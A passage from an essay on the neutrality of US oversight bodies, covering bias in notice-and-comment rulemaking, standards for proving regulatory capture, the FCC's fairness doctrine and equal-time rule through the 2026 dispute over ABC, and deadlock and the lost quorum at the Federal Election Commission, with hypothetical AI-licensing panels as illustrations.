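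In US notice-and-comment rulemaking, an agency publishes a draft rule, accepts comments from anyone, and must consider them before it issues the final version. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) describes this as a formal opportunity for all interested parties to comment and to put data and studies on the public record, where they can later support a challenge in court.

People with equal rights to influence a rule can have unequal reasons to use them. Suppose a draft rule would cost one company $10 million and benefit a million people by $20 each, for a total gain of twice the company's loss. The company can sensibly spend $200,000 on lawyers and engineers to oppose the rule, but hardly anyone will spend a weekend defending it for a $20 benefit.

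To look for the effect of this imbalance, Yackee and Yackee (2006) examined whether almost 1,700 comments had influenced the content of more than 30 final rules from 1994 to 2001. Only business commenters had an important influence. Their influence also rose with their share of the comments, so a growing imbalance in who takes part could increase bias even if the procedure stays the same.

Wagner and her co-authors studied 90 Environmental Protection Agency rulemakings on toxic substances. According to The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*, regulated firms submitted the vast majority of the detailed comments and dominated the informal meetings with officials. Groups representing the people the rules would protect filed only a few general comments. Courts add to the firms' advantage, because an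 agency that ignores a detailed technical objection risks losing a lawsuit but can safely say little in reply to general support.

None of this proves that agencies prefer business. Firms may know more about their own factories, and a good agency should correct mistakes in its drafts. A final rule that moves towards business may also have started from a draft that leaned the other way. The pattern isn't uniform either. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, the political scientist Maraam Dwidar reported that agencies change rules in response to interest groups, especially when the comments come from coalitions of different kinds of organisation.

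Gathering more public comments may not, alone, offset the advantage of private interests. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, finds that lobbying coalitions succeed more often when they mobilise more members of Congress. Those members side disproportionately with private interests, such as business-led coalitions, while public interest coalitions run most of the mass campaigns.

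### What it takes to prove capture

Critics often describe results like these as capture, but Carpenter and Moss set a demanding standard of proof for it. Someone alleging capture should:

1. give an account of the public interest that others could test and reject;
2. show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
3. show that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

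An outcome that pleases industry does not by itself meet any of these conditions. It may also be what the public interest requires, as when a regulator drops a test that never detected anything. The policy may have favoured the industry from the beginning, in which case it has not shifted. Or something else may have caused the shift, such as an election or the agency's own change of mind.

Suppose the AI panel approves 90% of applications from large developers and 60% from small ones. Large developers may have captured the panel, but they may instead submit better evidence, or the panel may be more familiar with their work. In a 2004 article, *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter argued that drug approval can favour established firms even when the regulator is only learning which products to trust and responding to political demands. To prove capture, a critic of the panel would need more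 evidence, such as records showing that large developers lobbied for an easier test and that the panel then made a change which its published reasons cannot explain and which leaves dangerous models on the market.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where regulation still does more good than harm, from strong capture, where the public would be better off without it. The difference affects the remedy, since abolishing a weakly captured agency would leave the public worse off.

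So high a standard will miss real cases, because companies seldom write down an intention to corrupt a regulator, and much of what they say to officials leaves no record. But a critic who cannot prove capture may still be able to show that an oversight body has lost its neutrality, and that is often enough to justify repairing it. The TVA's farm programme and the comment process, for example, can both favour one side even when no one has captured them.

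### Legitimate change

Some policy changes show democracy working as it should, such as stricter oversight after voters elect a government that promised it. In *The Political Economy of Law*, McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (writing as McNollgast) argue that the case for political control holds only if statutes reflect what citizens want and what citizens want carries moral weight. In *Democratic Rulemaking*, de Figueiredo and Stiglitz (2015) likewise use voters' preferences as one benchmark for judging how democratic agency rulemaking is. A rule can follow the wishes of the politicians in office and still not reflect what voters want.

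American law lets presidents redirect an agency by appointing officials who favour a new policy and dismissing many who do not. But McNollgast point out that an executive order cannot contradict a statute, and that appointees are still bound by their agency's legal mandate, budget and procedures.

Even on democratic grounds, politicians should probably not have complete control over agencies. Stephenson (2008), in *Optimal Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, argues that moderately insulating an agency from politicians can bring policy closer to what the majority wants, because an elected politician will almost always be to one side of it. Suppose the majority wants 5, presidents alternate between 3 and 7, and the agency always wants 7. If either the president or the agency decides alone, policy is always two points from what the majority wants. If they split the difference, policy is 5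 under one president and 7 under the other, which is one point away on average.

Even well-established regimes often reverse their rules. In 2023, the US Financial Stability Oversight Council tightened its framework for designating systemically important financial firms, and in 2026 it proposed to undo part of the change. Mehta (2026), who wants to adapt banking regulation to frontier AI, cites this in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* as a sign that mature regimes still follow political cycles.

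A rule's effects can also change when the facts around it change, so leaving the rule alone does not necessarily keep its effects constant. Galvin and Hacker (2020) consider this process, called drift, almost certainly the most pervasive of the less visible ways a policy changes. Callander and Krehbiel think political institutions could in principle cancel out drift completely but rarely do, because a winning coalition of legislators can benefit from it while making the losers worse off. Mehta proposes that an AI reporting scheme review its categories at least once a year, with a faster process for new kinds of risk.

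Updating can also move a baseline without anyone quite deciding to. Mehta's measure of the damage a model could do multiplies its computing power by scores for autonomy and reach, and he scores autonomy relative to the most autonomous system in the sector. Suppose a model scores 0.8, and a rival then releases a system twice as autonomous as the previous leader. The first model now scores 0.4, so its measured risk halves, although its capabilities have not changed. Mehta considers relative scoring appropriate for sector-wide risk, but his measure also helps determine how much protection an older model needs, and relative scoring is harder to defend for that purpose.

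Legitimacy and neutrality are separate. A government can lawfully turn a neutral body into a partisan one, and officials can make a biased body fairer without the authority to do so. To tell legitimate redirection from a loss of neutrality, an observer can check whether the people who made the change had the power to make it, did so openly, gave reasons that opponents could contest, and left their successors able to reverse it. The observer should then check whether the decision would stay the same if the parties' names were swapped.

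Suppose a new government decides that releasing a dangerous AI model is nineteen times as bad as restricting a safe one, where its predecessor had said nine times. The panel should then restrict any model with more than a 5% chance of being dangerous, instead of 10%. If the legislature enacts this publicly and the panel applies it to every developer, the panel has moved towards the licensers because they won an election, but it remains neutral between companies. Now suppose a minister leaves the threshold alone and privately asks the panel to begin with a company that has criticised the government. If the panel complies, it is no longer neutral between companies, even though the written rule is the same, because a friendlier company with the same model would not have been put first.

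Swapping names is a weaker test of neutrality when a rule names no one but fits only one company. A government might require licences for models above a computing threshold, and set the threshold so that only models from a company that criticises it need one. The threshold may still have a good technical basis, which outside experts can examine. If a company allied with the government later builds a model that large, how the government treats it will help show whether the rule was meant to apply to everyone.

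## The Federal Communications Commission and balance in broadcasting

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses American radio and television stations. For much of its history it has also judged whether they treat political opponents fairly, under two rules that name no party. Critics have accused Democrats of using one rule against conservative radio in the 1960s, and now accuse a Republican chairman of using the other against liberal television. Both accusations resemble the case of the minister who leaves the licensing threshold unchanged but asks the panel to begin with a critic.

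### Two rules about fairness

The fairness doctrine, which the FCC set out in a 1949 report, required each station to spend a reasonable amount of time on controversial issues of public importance and to give contrasting views on those issues a reasonable hearing. Stations did not have to give each view equal time or balance every programme. A station that aired a speech against a new dam on Monday could present the other side by interviewing one of the dam's engineers on Thursday, and it could choose which engineer to interview.

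The commission later made the doctrine more demanding. From 1963, a station that had sold time to one side of an issue and had not otherwise covered the other could not refuse the other side airtime for lack of a sponsor. Under a 1967 rule, a station that broadcast an attack on someone's honesty or character during a discussion of a controversial issue had to tell that person and offer time for a reply.

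The equal-time rule, which Congress wrote into the Communications Act of 1934, covers only candidates. In a notice to television stations, the FCC (2026) explains that a station that lets one legally qualified candidate use its facilities must offer an equal opportunity to every other candidate for the same office. An equal opportunity means comparable time and placement. The station records any free appearance in a public file, and rivals can then request comparable time.

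The equal-time rule worked more or less as designed in 2024, when Kamala Harris appeared in a sketch on NBC's *Saturday Night Live* just before the presidential election. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FCC chair's call for 'equal time' could have chilling effect on TV* (2026), NBC reported that she appeared for 90 seconds, Donald Trump's campaign asked for time, and the network gave it two free 60-second spots during sports coverage.

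In 1959 the commission told Chicago stations that because they had shown news film of the mayor, they also had to give airtime to a fringe candidate. Congress responded by exempting four kinds of programme: newscasts, news interviews, documentaries in which the candidate's appearance is incidental, and live coverage of news events. Each has to be "bona fide", and Congress left the commission to define the term.

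### What the rules left open

Applying the fairness doctrine required deciding which issues were controversial. In 1967 the FCC ruled that cigarette advertisements raised a controversial issue, so stations that carried them also had to carry messages about the dangers of smoking. The same reasoning could apply to almost any advertisement. A car advertisement, for example, implies a view about pollution. In 1974 the commission stopped applying the doctrine to ordinary product advertising.

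Even when everyone agreed that a programme was controversial, they could disagree about its subject. In 1972 NBC broadcast *Pensions: The Broken Promise*, a documentary about workers who had lost their pensions. The FCC thought the issue was how well private pension plans worked in general, which would have required NBC to broadcast more from the plans' defenders. NBC thought the issue was the failure of some plans, and hardly anyone disputed that some had failed. A panel of appeal judges sided with NBC in 1974, ruling that the commission should defer to a broadcaster's reasonable view of its own programme.

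The phrase "contrasting views" did not specify how many sides stations had to air. The FCC mostly let stations choose which views to include, but its 1964 guide to the fairness doctrine stated that the commission did not intend to make time available to communists.

The hard question in applying the equal-time rule is what counts as news. The FCC considers whether a programme is regularly scheduled, whether the broadcaster or an independent producer controls it, and whether the producers choose content and guests for newsworthiness or for partisan purposes. Anyone can check the first two from a schedule and a contract. The third requires the commission to judge why producers chose their content and guests, and a government agency is badly placed to do that when the programme criticises the government.

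### Complaints as a political tool

In November 1964 a radio station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, broadcast a talk in which the Reverend Billy James Hargis attacked the journalist Fred Cook. Cook had written a hostile book about Barry Goldwater, that year's Republican presidential candidate. He asked for free time to reply, the station wanted him to pay, and the FCC sided with Cook.

The Supreme Court upheld the commission in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969) without a dissent. Justice Byron White reasoned that more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies, so the government could require licence holders to share their frequencies. He put the rights of viewers and listeners before those of broadcasters. He acknowledged that the Court might have to reconsider if the doctrine reduced coverage of public issues, but he thought that possibility was speculative.

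Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, found a political campaign behind the case. He reported in *The Good Guys, the Bad Guys and the First Amendment* (1976) that the Democratic National Committee had monitored right-wing programmes, encouraged demands for reply time and ordered 50,000 copies of Cook's book. For 1964, the party counted more than 1,000 letters to stations and nearly 1,700 hours of free time. Bill Ruder, a former Kennedy administration official, told Friendly that the strategy was to "challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until they found it too expensive to continue.

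Cook denied that he had acted for the party. Ruder was also recalling events from about a decade earlier, and party workers reporting to their superiors have reason to exaggerate. But Paul Matzko's *The Radio Right* (2020), which draws on archives from the period, supports Friendly on the main point, that people around President Kennedy wanted to use the doctrine against conservative radio. The number of programmes they drove off the air is much less certain.

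The strategy could have worked even if every ruling was fair. Suppose a small station sells a political preacher 15 minutes a week for $50, and one talk in five brings a demand for a free reply. Over five weeks the station earns $250, but it gives up a $50 slot for the reply and pays a lawyer $300 to answer the demand. It loses $100 and will probably drop the preacher. The person who demanded the reply may have been entitled to it, as Cook probably was. A party could therefore benefit from an even-handed rule by making sure that its supporters complained more than the other side's did.

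In October 1969 Jeb Magruder, an aide in the Nixon White House, counted 21 requests from the president in about a month for a response to coverage he considered unfair. Magruder proposed replacing these scattered complaints with official monitoring by the FCC. In September 1972, while the *Washington Post* was investigating Watergate, Nixon remarked on tape that the newspaper's owner would have trouble renewing its television licences. Challengers, some with ties to Nixon, soon filed against the licences of the company's two Florida stations.

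These documents are good evidence of what the White House wanted, but the challenges failed, and the commission did not always side with Nixon. In 1970, under a chairman he had appointed, it ruled that the networks had carried so many of his speeches on Vietnam that they owed his opponents prime time to answer. Well under 1% of the thousands of fairness complaints that reached the FCC in the mid-1970s ended in a finding against a station. So the commission may have been fairly neutral, and the threat of a complaint may have influenced broadcasters more than its rulings did.

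### Why the commission gave up the doctrine

In a 1985 report, the FCC concluded that stations avoided controversy to prevent complaints, a possibility White had dismissed. It also concluded that the growth of radio, television and cable had weakened the scarcity argument for the fairness doctrine. Its evidence of avoidance came largely from broadcasters, who wanted the doctrine abolished.

The commission left the doctrine in place for two more years because it was unsure whether Congress had made it law. A federal appeals court decided in 1986 that Congress had not. Congress then passed a bill that would have made the doctrine law, with support from conservatives such as Phyllis Schlafly and liberals such as Ralph Nader, but President Reagan vetoed it in June 1987. That August the commission dropped the doctrine in a case about a Syracuse television station that had carried advertisements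 for a nuclear power plant.

In *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?* (1997), the economists Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa tested the commission's claim that the doctrine had discouraged discussion. They reasoned that if it had, stations should have broadcast more discussion after 1987. They tracked the share of radio stations' reported formats devoted to news, talk and public affairs between 1975 and 1995. On AM radio that share rose from about 7% in 1987 to about 28% in 1995. The rise on FM was much smaller.

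AM radio was changing in other ways during those years. Listeners had moved to FM for music, so AM stations needed programming that sounded acceptable on a poorer signal. Satellites also made national talk shows cheap to distribute, and Rush Limbaugh's began in 1988. Hazlett and Sosa could answer the point about FM, since it had overtaken AM by the end of the 1970s and the surge in talk came a decade later. But the repeal applied to every station on the same day, so they had no stations still under the doctrine for comparison.

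The repeal probably contributed to the fourfold rise, and the rise makes it hard to argue that the doctrine was increasing political talk. However, a station's format label doesn't show whether its listeners heard more than one side. Conservative hosts came to dominate the new talk stations, so the repeal was no more neutral in its effects than the doctrine had been.

### The commission under Brendan Carr

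Trump made Brendan Carr chairman in January 2025. Carr has relied more on the Communications Act's instruction to license stations in the "public interest", a term Congress never defined, than on any single rule. He has also revived the FCC's policy against news distortion, which dates from the late 1960s and forbids stations from deliberately slanting the news. The commission has traditionally wanted evidence from outside the broadcast, such as an order from management to falsify a report, so that it does not have to judge the journalism.

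Shortly before Carr took over, the outgoing Democratic chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, dismissed four complaints together. A conservative group had brought three of them, about ABC's handling of a presidential debate, CBS's editing of a Harris interview on *60 Minutes*, and Harris's appearance in a sketch on NBC. The fourth, from the Media and Democracy Project, asked the FCC not to renew the licence of Fox's Philadelphia station because the Fox News cable channel had broadcast false claims about the 2020 election. Within a week, Carr's commission revived the first three and left the fourth dismissed. In late 2026, Law360's *FCC Denies It's Foot-Dragging Review Of Philly TV License* reported that the agency was asking an appeals court not to make it review the Fox challenge.

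The FCC does not regulate the content of cable channels, which is a neutral reason for treating Fox differently. That reason doesn't explain why the FCC revived the NBC complaint. Terry and Ugland (2026) point out in *Unequal Enforcement Of The Equal Time Rule* that NBC had offered Trump time, so there was no violation.

The CBS complaint overlapped with a private lawsuit by Trump over the same interview. CBS's owner, Paramount, paid $16 million to settle the lawsuit in July 2025. The FCC approved the company's sale later that month, after the buyers promised to appoint an ombudsman to hear complaints of bias. A company that needs the commission's approval has a strong reason to make concessions rather than risk refusing, though the sequence does not prove there was a bargain.

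In November 2025 former commissioners from both parties asked the FCC to abolish the news distortion policy, but Carr refused. The former commissioners included Mark Fowler, whom Reagan had appointed as chairman and who had campaigned against the fairness doctrine.

The commission then turned to the equal-time rule. In January 2026 its Media Bureau told television stations that it had seen no evidence that any current late-night or daytime talk show qualified for the rule's exemption for bona fide news. Many stations had assumed otherwise since 2006, when the bureau exempted interviews on *The Tonight Show with Jay Leno*. In February 2026 the FCC opened an investigation of *The View*, an ABC daytime show whose hosts often criticise Trump, after an appearance by James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate.

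ABC petitioned in May for a ruling that *The View* was exempt from the equal-time rule, and the FCC asked the public whether the show chose its guests for their newsworthiness. Noveck (2026), in *ABC fights back against FCC regulators in dispute over 'The View'*, reported that the FCC had received more than 77,000 comments by July and that ABC was relying on a 2002 FCC decision in the show's favour. The commission describes that decision as a letter from a staff member. UA.News' *Carr vows continued pressure on broadcasters after ABC court win*, which summarises a report by Ars Technica, said that extending equal time to talk shows was still only a possibility at the end of November.

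On 27 April Trump called for the ABC host Jimmy Kimmel to be fired over a joke about the first lady. The next day the commission's Media Bureau ordered the network's eight stations to apply within a month to renew their licences, although none was due for renewal before 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *Former Prosecutor Praises ABC for Choosing To 'Fight Back'*. ABC and its parent, Disney, sued in August.

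On 25 November Judge Loren AliKhan ordered the commission to stop its early review of ABC's licences while the case continues. She found that ABC was likely to prove retaliation and cited at least 11 occasions on which Trump had publicly urged the FCC to take away the network's licences, according to CBS News' *Judge temporarily blocks FCC from reviewing ABC's licenses after network alleged retaliation*. Carr said the commission would appeal and was moving against broadcasters on "dozens of different fronts", as TV Technology's *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Striking Down ABC License Review* reported.

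### Neglected duties or selected targets

The commission's defenders have a respectable legal case on equal time. Congress passed the rule, and stations get valuable frequencies on condition that they serve the public. The 2006 ruling came from staff, concerned one programme and departed from a 1960 decision about an earlier version of the same show. Carr also argues that a host who dislikes the rule can move to cable, streaming or a podcast. "Everyone's going to get fair and even-handed treatment," he promised, as quoted in NewscastStudio's *FCC's selective enforcement of equal time rule raises questions about political motivations* (2026).

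Supporters also point to lopsided guest lists. The Washington Examiner's *FCC warns late-night and daytime talk shows about political equal-time exemptions* cites the Media Research Center, a conservative monitoring group, which counted 31 Democrats and no elected Republicans on late-night shows in the second half of 2025. The Western Journal's *'Escalating Pressures' from the FCC Have Impacted 'The View's' Guest List* reports that the same group counted 128 left-leaning guests and two conservatives on *The View* in all of 2025.

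Even if the counts are right, they use the wrong baseline for the equal-time rule, which applies only to candidates for the same office. Most guests are not running for office. The counts also leave out how many Republicans the shows invited. Federal tests of political balance in AI models also depend on the choice of what to count.

PJ Media's *The View Wants a News Exemption* (2026) makes a better argument. Carr had posted clips of the show, including one in which a host told viewers to vote Democrat in November. PJ Media accepts that hosts may say such things, but thinks such remarks give the FCC a legitimate reason to ask how the producers choose which candidates appear. That question is fair, and would be equally fair to ask of a conservative radio host.

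The January notice was for television only. Carr agreed that the rule covers radio too, but said there "wasn't a relevant precedent" being misread on the radio side, according to TheWrap's *FCC Chairman Responds to Kimmel After Equal Time Rule Change*. This is the weakest part of his case, because a radio precedent did exist. Terry and Ugland note that the commission had also extended the news interview exemption to Howard Stern's old radio show. If the ruling about Leno can't protect other television shows, the Stern ruling can't protect the rest of talk radio either, so the commission had as much reason to warn radio stations, even if nobody was misreading the Stern ruling. The law firm Wiley, in *FCC Equal Opportunities Rule May Apply to Talk Shows* (2026), concluded that the guidance appeared to apply equally to radio stations.

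The government maintains that Kimmel had nothing to do with the early review of the ABC licences. Its lawyers say the FCC had been investigating possible employment discrimination at Disney since 2025, had received inadequate answers and needed more information. AliKhan did not believe this explanation. Freedom Bunker's *Biden Judge Freezes Carr's War On ABC* (2026) quotes her calling the early renewal order the "harshest" tool available and one the commission "had not used in over half a century". President Biden appointed her, and her order is not a final judgment, but her main evidence is dates and public statements that anyone can check.

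The evidence against the commission is therefore stronger on the licences than on the talk shows. On the shows, Carr may have the better reading of an old precedent, though no court has yet ruled on *The View*.

### How selective enforcement works

Enforcement is selective when officials apply a rule to some of the people it covers and spare others for reasons unrelated to the rule. Selective enforcement differs somewhat from conversion, which requires a new purpose or reading, because officials can enforce a rule selectively while reading it as their predecessors did. It is also not capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense if a politician, rather than the regulated industry, is responsible for it.

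Suppose 100 talk shows break the equal-time rule, 50 with liberal hosts and 50 with conservative ones, and the commission has enough staff for ten cases. If it draws them at random, it will pursue about five of each. If it instead picks the ten shows that have been rudest about the president, all ten will lose their appeals, because they did break the rule. Every decision is correct, yet the other 90 hosts have learned that criticizing the president can get them prosecuted. An appeal cannot fix this, because it examines only the case that was brought, and the bias lies in which cases the commission left out.

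Regulators have to choose which cases to pursue, and American courts usually leave that choice to them. AliKhan accepted that the FCC may enforce the law "in the manner it sees fit", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Free Speech Advocates Say Ruling Against FCC Carries Lesson for Media Outlets*, but not to punish speech it dislikes. A challenger normally has to prove such a motive, and officials seldom state one publicly. ABC's case was unusual because the president and the chairman had discussed its licences in public, and a chairman who took the same action but said less about it might have won.

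### The five questions

The equal-time rule is neutral between candidates for the same office on the same station. In practice it favours the larger parties, because the commission has treated debates as news events since 1975, so a station can broadcast a debate between two candidates without having to offer equal time to a third. The fairness doctrine was meant to be neutral between views, but it did not extend to communists. Neither rule covered newspapers, and the equal-time rule, the only one still in force, does not cover podcasts.

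Both rules left their central terms to the judgement of stations first, then of the people who complained, and then of the commission. In 2026 the Media Bureau did much of this work, issuing both the talk-show notice and the order to ABC. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the commission, called the notice misleading because a real change of rules would normally involve public comment and a vote. A vote might not have helped her, because the other two commissioners, Carr and Olivia Trusty, are both Trump nominees (Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*).

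Democrats probably gained something from the fairness doctrine in 1964, and conservative radio gained a great deal after 1987. It is less clear who gains now. The simplest way for a show to obey the equal-time rule is to invite no candidates, because then it owes no time to their opponents. *The View* has done roughly that. Tani (2026), in *'The View' throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry*, reported in July that the show had cut its candidate bookings since February, and Disney said in its lawsuit that the show had hosted no candidates since then. ABC also put a candidate's interview with Kimmel on YouTube instead of television. This probably hurts challengers more than incumbents, who make news by governing.

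Courts limited the fairness doctrine in particular cases, and the commission itself finally dropped it. AliKhan's injunction stopped the licence review, but she refused ABC's request for a wider ban on threats because the network had not specified what it feared. Her order also took almost seven months and came three weeks after the midterm elections. Carr could correct selective enforcement sooner by having the FCC publish its criteria for opening cases and apply each new interpretation of its rules to radio and television on the same day.

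## The Federal Election Commission and the tied vote

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the rules on how candidates for Congress and the presidency, and the groups that support them, raise and spend money. Congress created it in 1974, after the Watergate scandal. No party may hold more than three of the FEC's six seats, whereas the president's party usually has a majority on the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The FEC needs four votes to open an investigation, impose a fine or write a rule, so neither party can do any of these things alone.

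### How a tie decides a case

Anyone can file a complaint. The commission's lawyers study it and make a recommendation, and the commissioners vote on whether there is "reason to believe" that someone broke the law. If four vote yes, the staff investigate. The commission also needs four votes to find probable cause, and four to go to court if it can't reach a settlement. A 3–3 split at any of these points normally ends the case.

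The rule treats the two parties alike, because swapping their names would not change any result. But it favors inaction, as supermajority rules generally do, because three votes are enough to block a case but not to open one.

Vacancies make it even easier to block a case. Blocking takes three members on a full commission, two when there are five members, and one when there are four. With three or fewer members, the commission cannot act.

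The importance of the default also depends on how often commissioners disagree, because it decides every case on which the two blocs split. If they went from splitting on 5% of cases to splitting on half, the commission could drift, in Mahoney and Thelen's sense, towards leniency simply because its members had grown further apart.

### Counting the ties

In her 2017 report *Dysfunction and Deadlock*, Democratic commissioner Ann Ravel argued that ties in enforcement cases had become far more common over the previous decade. Republican commissioners have answered such criticism by pointing out how often the members agree. Both sides can be right because they may be counting different things.

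As an invented example, suppose the commission closes 100 cases in a year. Eighty are routine, and 20 involve a serious dispute about what the law means. The commission ties on 12 of those 20. Each tied case takes two votes, the tie and a unanimous vote to close the file, and every other case takes three. The commission has tied on 12 of 288 votes (4%), in 12 of 100 cases (12%) and in 12 of 20 serious disputes (60%). The last figure is the most useful for judging neutrality, since the default matters only where commissioners disagree, but it depends on someone's judgment of which disputes are serious. None of the three figures includes complaints that people never file because they expect a tie.

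Commissioners tend to agree about missed deadlines and contributions over the legal limit, where the facts mostly settle the matter. They tend to split over what the law covers, such as when a group that spends money on elections becomes a political committee and must name its donors. NOTUS's *Trump Nominates Two Republicans to FEC, Paving Path to End Monthslong 'Shutdown'* reported frequent deadlocks "along ideological lines" on high-profile matters. One Democratic commissioner, in a statement posted on the Election Law Blog, accused "obstructionist colleagues" of killing most major cases, though this is an opponent's description and not based on a count of cases.

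The Republican Party's Senate and House campaign committees, NRSC and NRCC (2025), told a federal appeals court that enforcement had not stopped. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026) gives this some support, reporting that the commission closed 180 cases and imposed about $1 million in penalties in the 12 months before May 2025. But some of those cases may have been dismissed, and the penalties average less than $6,000 per closed case. The figures are consistent with a commission that agrees on small violations and ties on large ones, but they don't prove it.

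### Whether a court can review a tie

Congress allowed anyone whose complaint the commission dismisses to ask a federal court to declare the dismissal contrary to law. If the court does so and the commission fails to comply within 30 days, the complainant can sue the alleged violator directly. In an opinion quoted by the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW, 2021), Judge Cornelia Pillard called court review an "institutional check on political deadlock".

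When the commission ties, it has no collective reason for a judge to examine, so courts look at the statement of the members who voted against proceeding. These members are called the controlling commissioners, even though they were not a majority.

In 2014 CREW complained that New Models, a non-profit that later closed, had broken the rules for political committees. The FEC reports that its commissioners split 2–2. The two who opposed the case concluded in a legal analysis that New Models was not a political committee. In the final paragraph they added that they were also using prosecutorial discretion, because the activity was old and the group no longer seemed active.

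That paragraph decided the lawsuit, because a divided D.C. Circuit panel held in *Citizens for Responsibility v. FEC* (2021), usually called *New Models*, that it could not review a dismissal based "even in part on enforcement discretion". The full court refused to rehear the case in December 2022 (D.C. Circuit, 2022). In an opinion accompanying the order, Judge Neomi Rao defended the result by citing *Heckler v. Chaney*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision that treats a refusal to prosecute as a decision for the executive branch. Judge Patricia Millett dissented, objecting in a passage reproduced by the Election Law Blog that a minority of commissioners could now make far-reaching legal rulings and protect them from review by briefly mentioning discretion.

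Rao's argument is strong when commissioners actually dismiss a case for lack of resources, because judges are poorly equipped to decide whether an old case deserves staff time. It is weaker for the commissioners' legal analysis, from which every similar group learns what it may do. Commissioners who oppose a case can easily add a sentence about discretion, so they can largely choose whether a court will review their reading of the law.

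The precedent may not last. In January 2024 another panel applied it to a tied vote about Senator Rick Scott and a political group he had chaired, but the full court threw out that judgment in October and agreed to hear the case itself. The judges heard argument in February 2025 and had not ruled by July 2026, a delay that The Volokh Conspiracy's *What Happened to End Citizens United PAC v. FEC?* (2026) criticizes.

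Other forms of inaction can still be challenged. In 2023 the same court held that the commission had broken the law by dismissing a complaint against the Trump campaign without a timely explanation, according to Campaign Legal Center's *End Citizens United v. FEC (Trump campaign)*. Giffords, a gun safety group, sued in 2019 because the commission had failed to act on its complaints about the National Rifle Association (NRA), and won the right to sue NRA affiliates itself. The NRA failed to overturn that judgment in September 2026, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Giffords v. Federal Election Commission Opinion*.

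The New York Times reported in 2021 that some Democratic commissioners had declined to vote to close certain files after a tie. A court could then conclude that the commission had done nothing, and let the complainant sue. Both blocs have therefore used a deadlock to get a result for which they lacked four votes.

### An empty commission

Since May 2025 the commission has lacked the four members it needs for a quorum, so it cannot hold the votes that might end in a tie. Sean Cooksey, a Republican, resigned in January 2025 to work for Vice President Vance. Weeks later President Trump removed the Democratic chair, Ellen Weintraub, who called her dismissal illegal. Another Republican, Allen Dickerson, left by the end of April, which reduced the commission to three members. A third Republican resigned in October, leaving only two Democrats.

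CBS News found that pending enforcement cases rose from 154 to 307 in a year. The staff can still publish financial reports and accept complaints, but nobody can vote to investigate the complaints. One stalled complaint alleges that Trump illegally controls MAGA Inc., a group that can raise unlimited money. The group denies this. Another, from a conservative organisation, concerns Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's campaign spending. In July 2026, two members of Congress asked for help to stop AI chatbots from giving voters false information, and one of the remaining commissioners replied that the agency "cannot proceed".

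Bradley Smith, a former Republican commissioner, told NOTUS that the lost quorum made little difference to the 2026 campaign because, even with a quorum, the commission was unlikely to punish a violation from that summer before election day. He is probably right about the timing. But the law allows only five years to bring a case, and *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that nearly a third of the backlog was close to that limit by December. For those cases, a long enough delay has the same result as a dismissal, without any commissioner having to give a reason.

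Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, in February 2026. A Senate committee approved them on party lines on 1 December, a month before Democrats were due to take control of the chamber. If the full Senate confirms them, the commission will have two members from each party, and any one of them could block a case because all four must agree before the commission can act.

### The case for the tie

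Ten former Republican commissioners urged the Senate to fill the seats. They wrote that the bipartisan structure "prevents either political party from exercising biased control" (quoted in Greenwood, 2026, *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees*).

Campaign finance law is unusually dangerous to enforce because commissioners may be investigating people who are trying to remove their party from power. Suppose the commission had five members and three from the president's party could act alone. They could open a case against the leading challenger in September, demand records from donors, and drop the case after the election. By then, the investigation might have helped defeat the challenger. Under the four-vote rule, at least one commissioner from outside the president's party has to agree before the commission can open a case. This also makes the penalties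 it does impose more credible.

On this view, letting some violators go is better than risking partisan enforcement. Voters can punish a politician for a known violation, but they can't easily rerun an election that a partisan investigation has spoiled. A defender of the tie openly treats wrongful enforcement as much worse than wrongful inaction.

The FCC's recent treatment of ABC strengthens this argument. On a full FEC, a chairman who wanted to punish the president's critics would have needed a vote from outside his party. Even after Trump removed Weintraub, his party was well short of the four votes it needed to use the commission against his opponents.

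The protection has limits, though. The Justice Department, which answers to the president, can prosecute deliberate violations of the same law without asking the commission. And the price of inaction may not fall equally on both parties. Suppose there are ten well-founded complaints against each of two parties, A and B, and each party has three commissioners:

| How the commissioners vote | Cases against A that proceed | Cases against B that proceed |
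|---|---|---|
| Both blocs support every case | 10 | 10 |
| Each bloc protects its own party | 0 | 0 |
| A's bloc supports every case and B's opposes every case | 0 | 0 |
| A's bloc supports every case and B's protects only its own party | 10 | 0 |

In the last row, party A suffers because its commissioners were willing to pursue cases against their own side. In the row above, the parties fare equally, but the commissioners who want less enforcement always get their way.

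Cooksey's resignation letter suggests that he would have placed himself in the third row. In *Letter from Commissioner Sean Cooksey to President Joseph Biden*, Cooksey (2025) took pride in "lessening burdens on freedom of speech" and wrote that an agency regulating political speech must act with restraint. Many people share that view, but it is a substantive value commitment, and on a tied vote it prevails without a majority. Critics who suspect party loyalty instead would need to compare how each bloc voted on similar conduct by the two parties, because the second and third rows produce the same number of ties.

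The danger of partisan prosecution also doesn't justify exempting tied votes from court review, because a judge who rejects a bad reading of the law doesn't give the majority party control of the commission. Defenders have a stronger argument against the private lawsuits that can follow. The Institute for Free Speech, which Smith founded, warns that these suits let groups use campaign finance law against their enemies, and Giffords and the NRA are opponents. Congress could address that concern by keeping court review and narrowing the right to sue.

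### The five questions

The voting rule treats Republicans and Democrats neutrally but doesn't give independents the same protection, because three commissioners from each party could agree to pursue an independent. Dan Osborn, an independent candidate for the Senate in Nebraska in 2026, faced complaints about his use of campaign money. His campaign called the complaints politically motivated, and no commissioner had a party reason to defend him.

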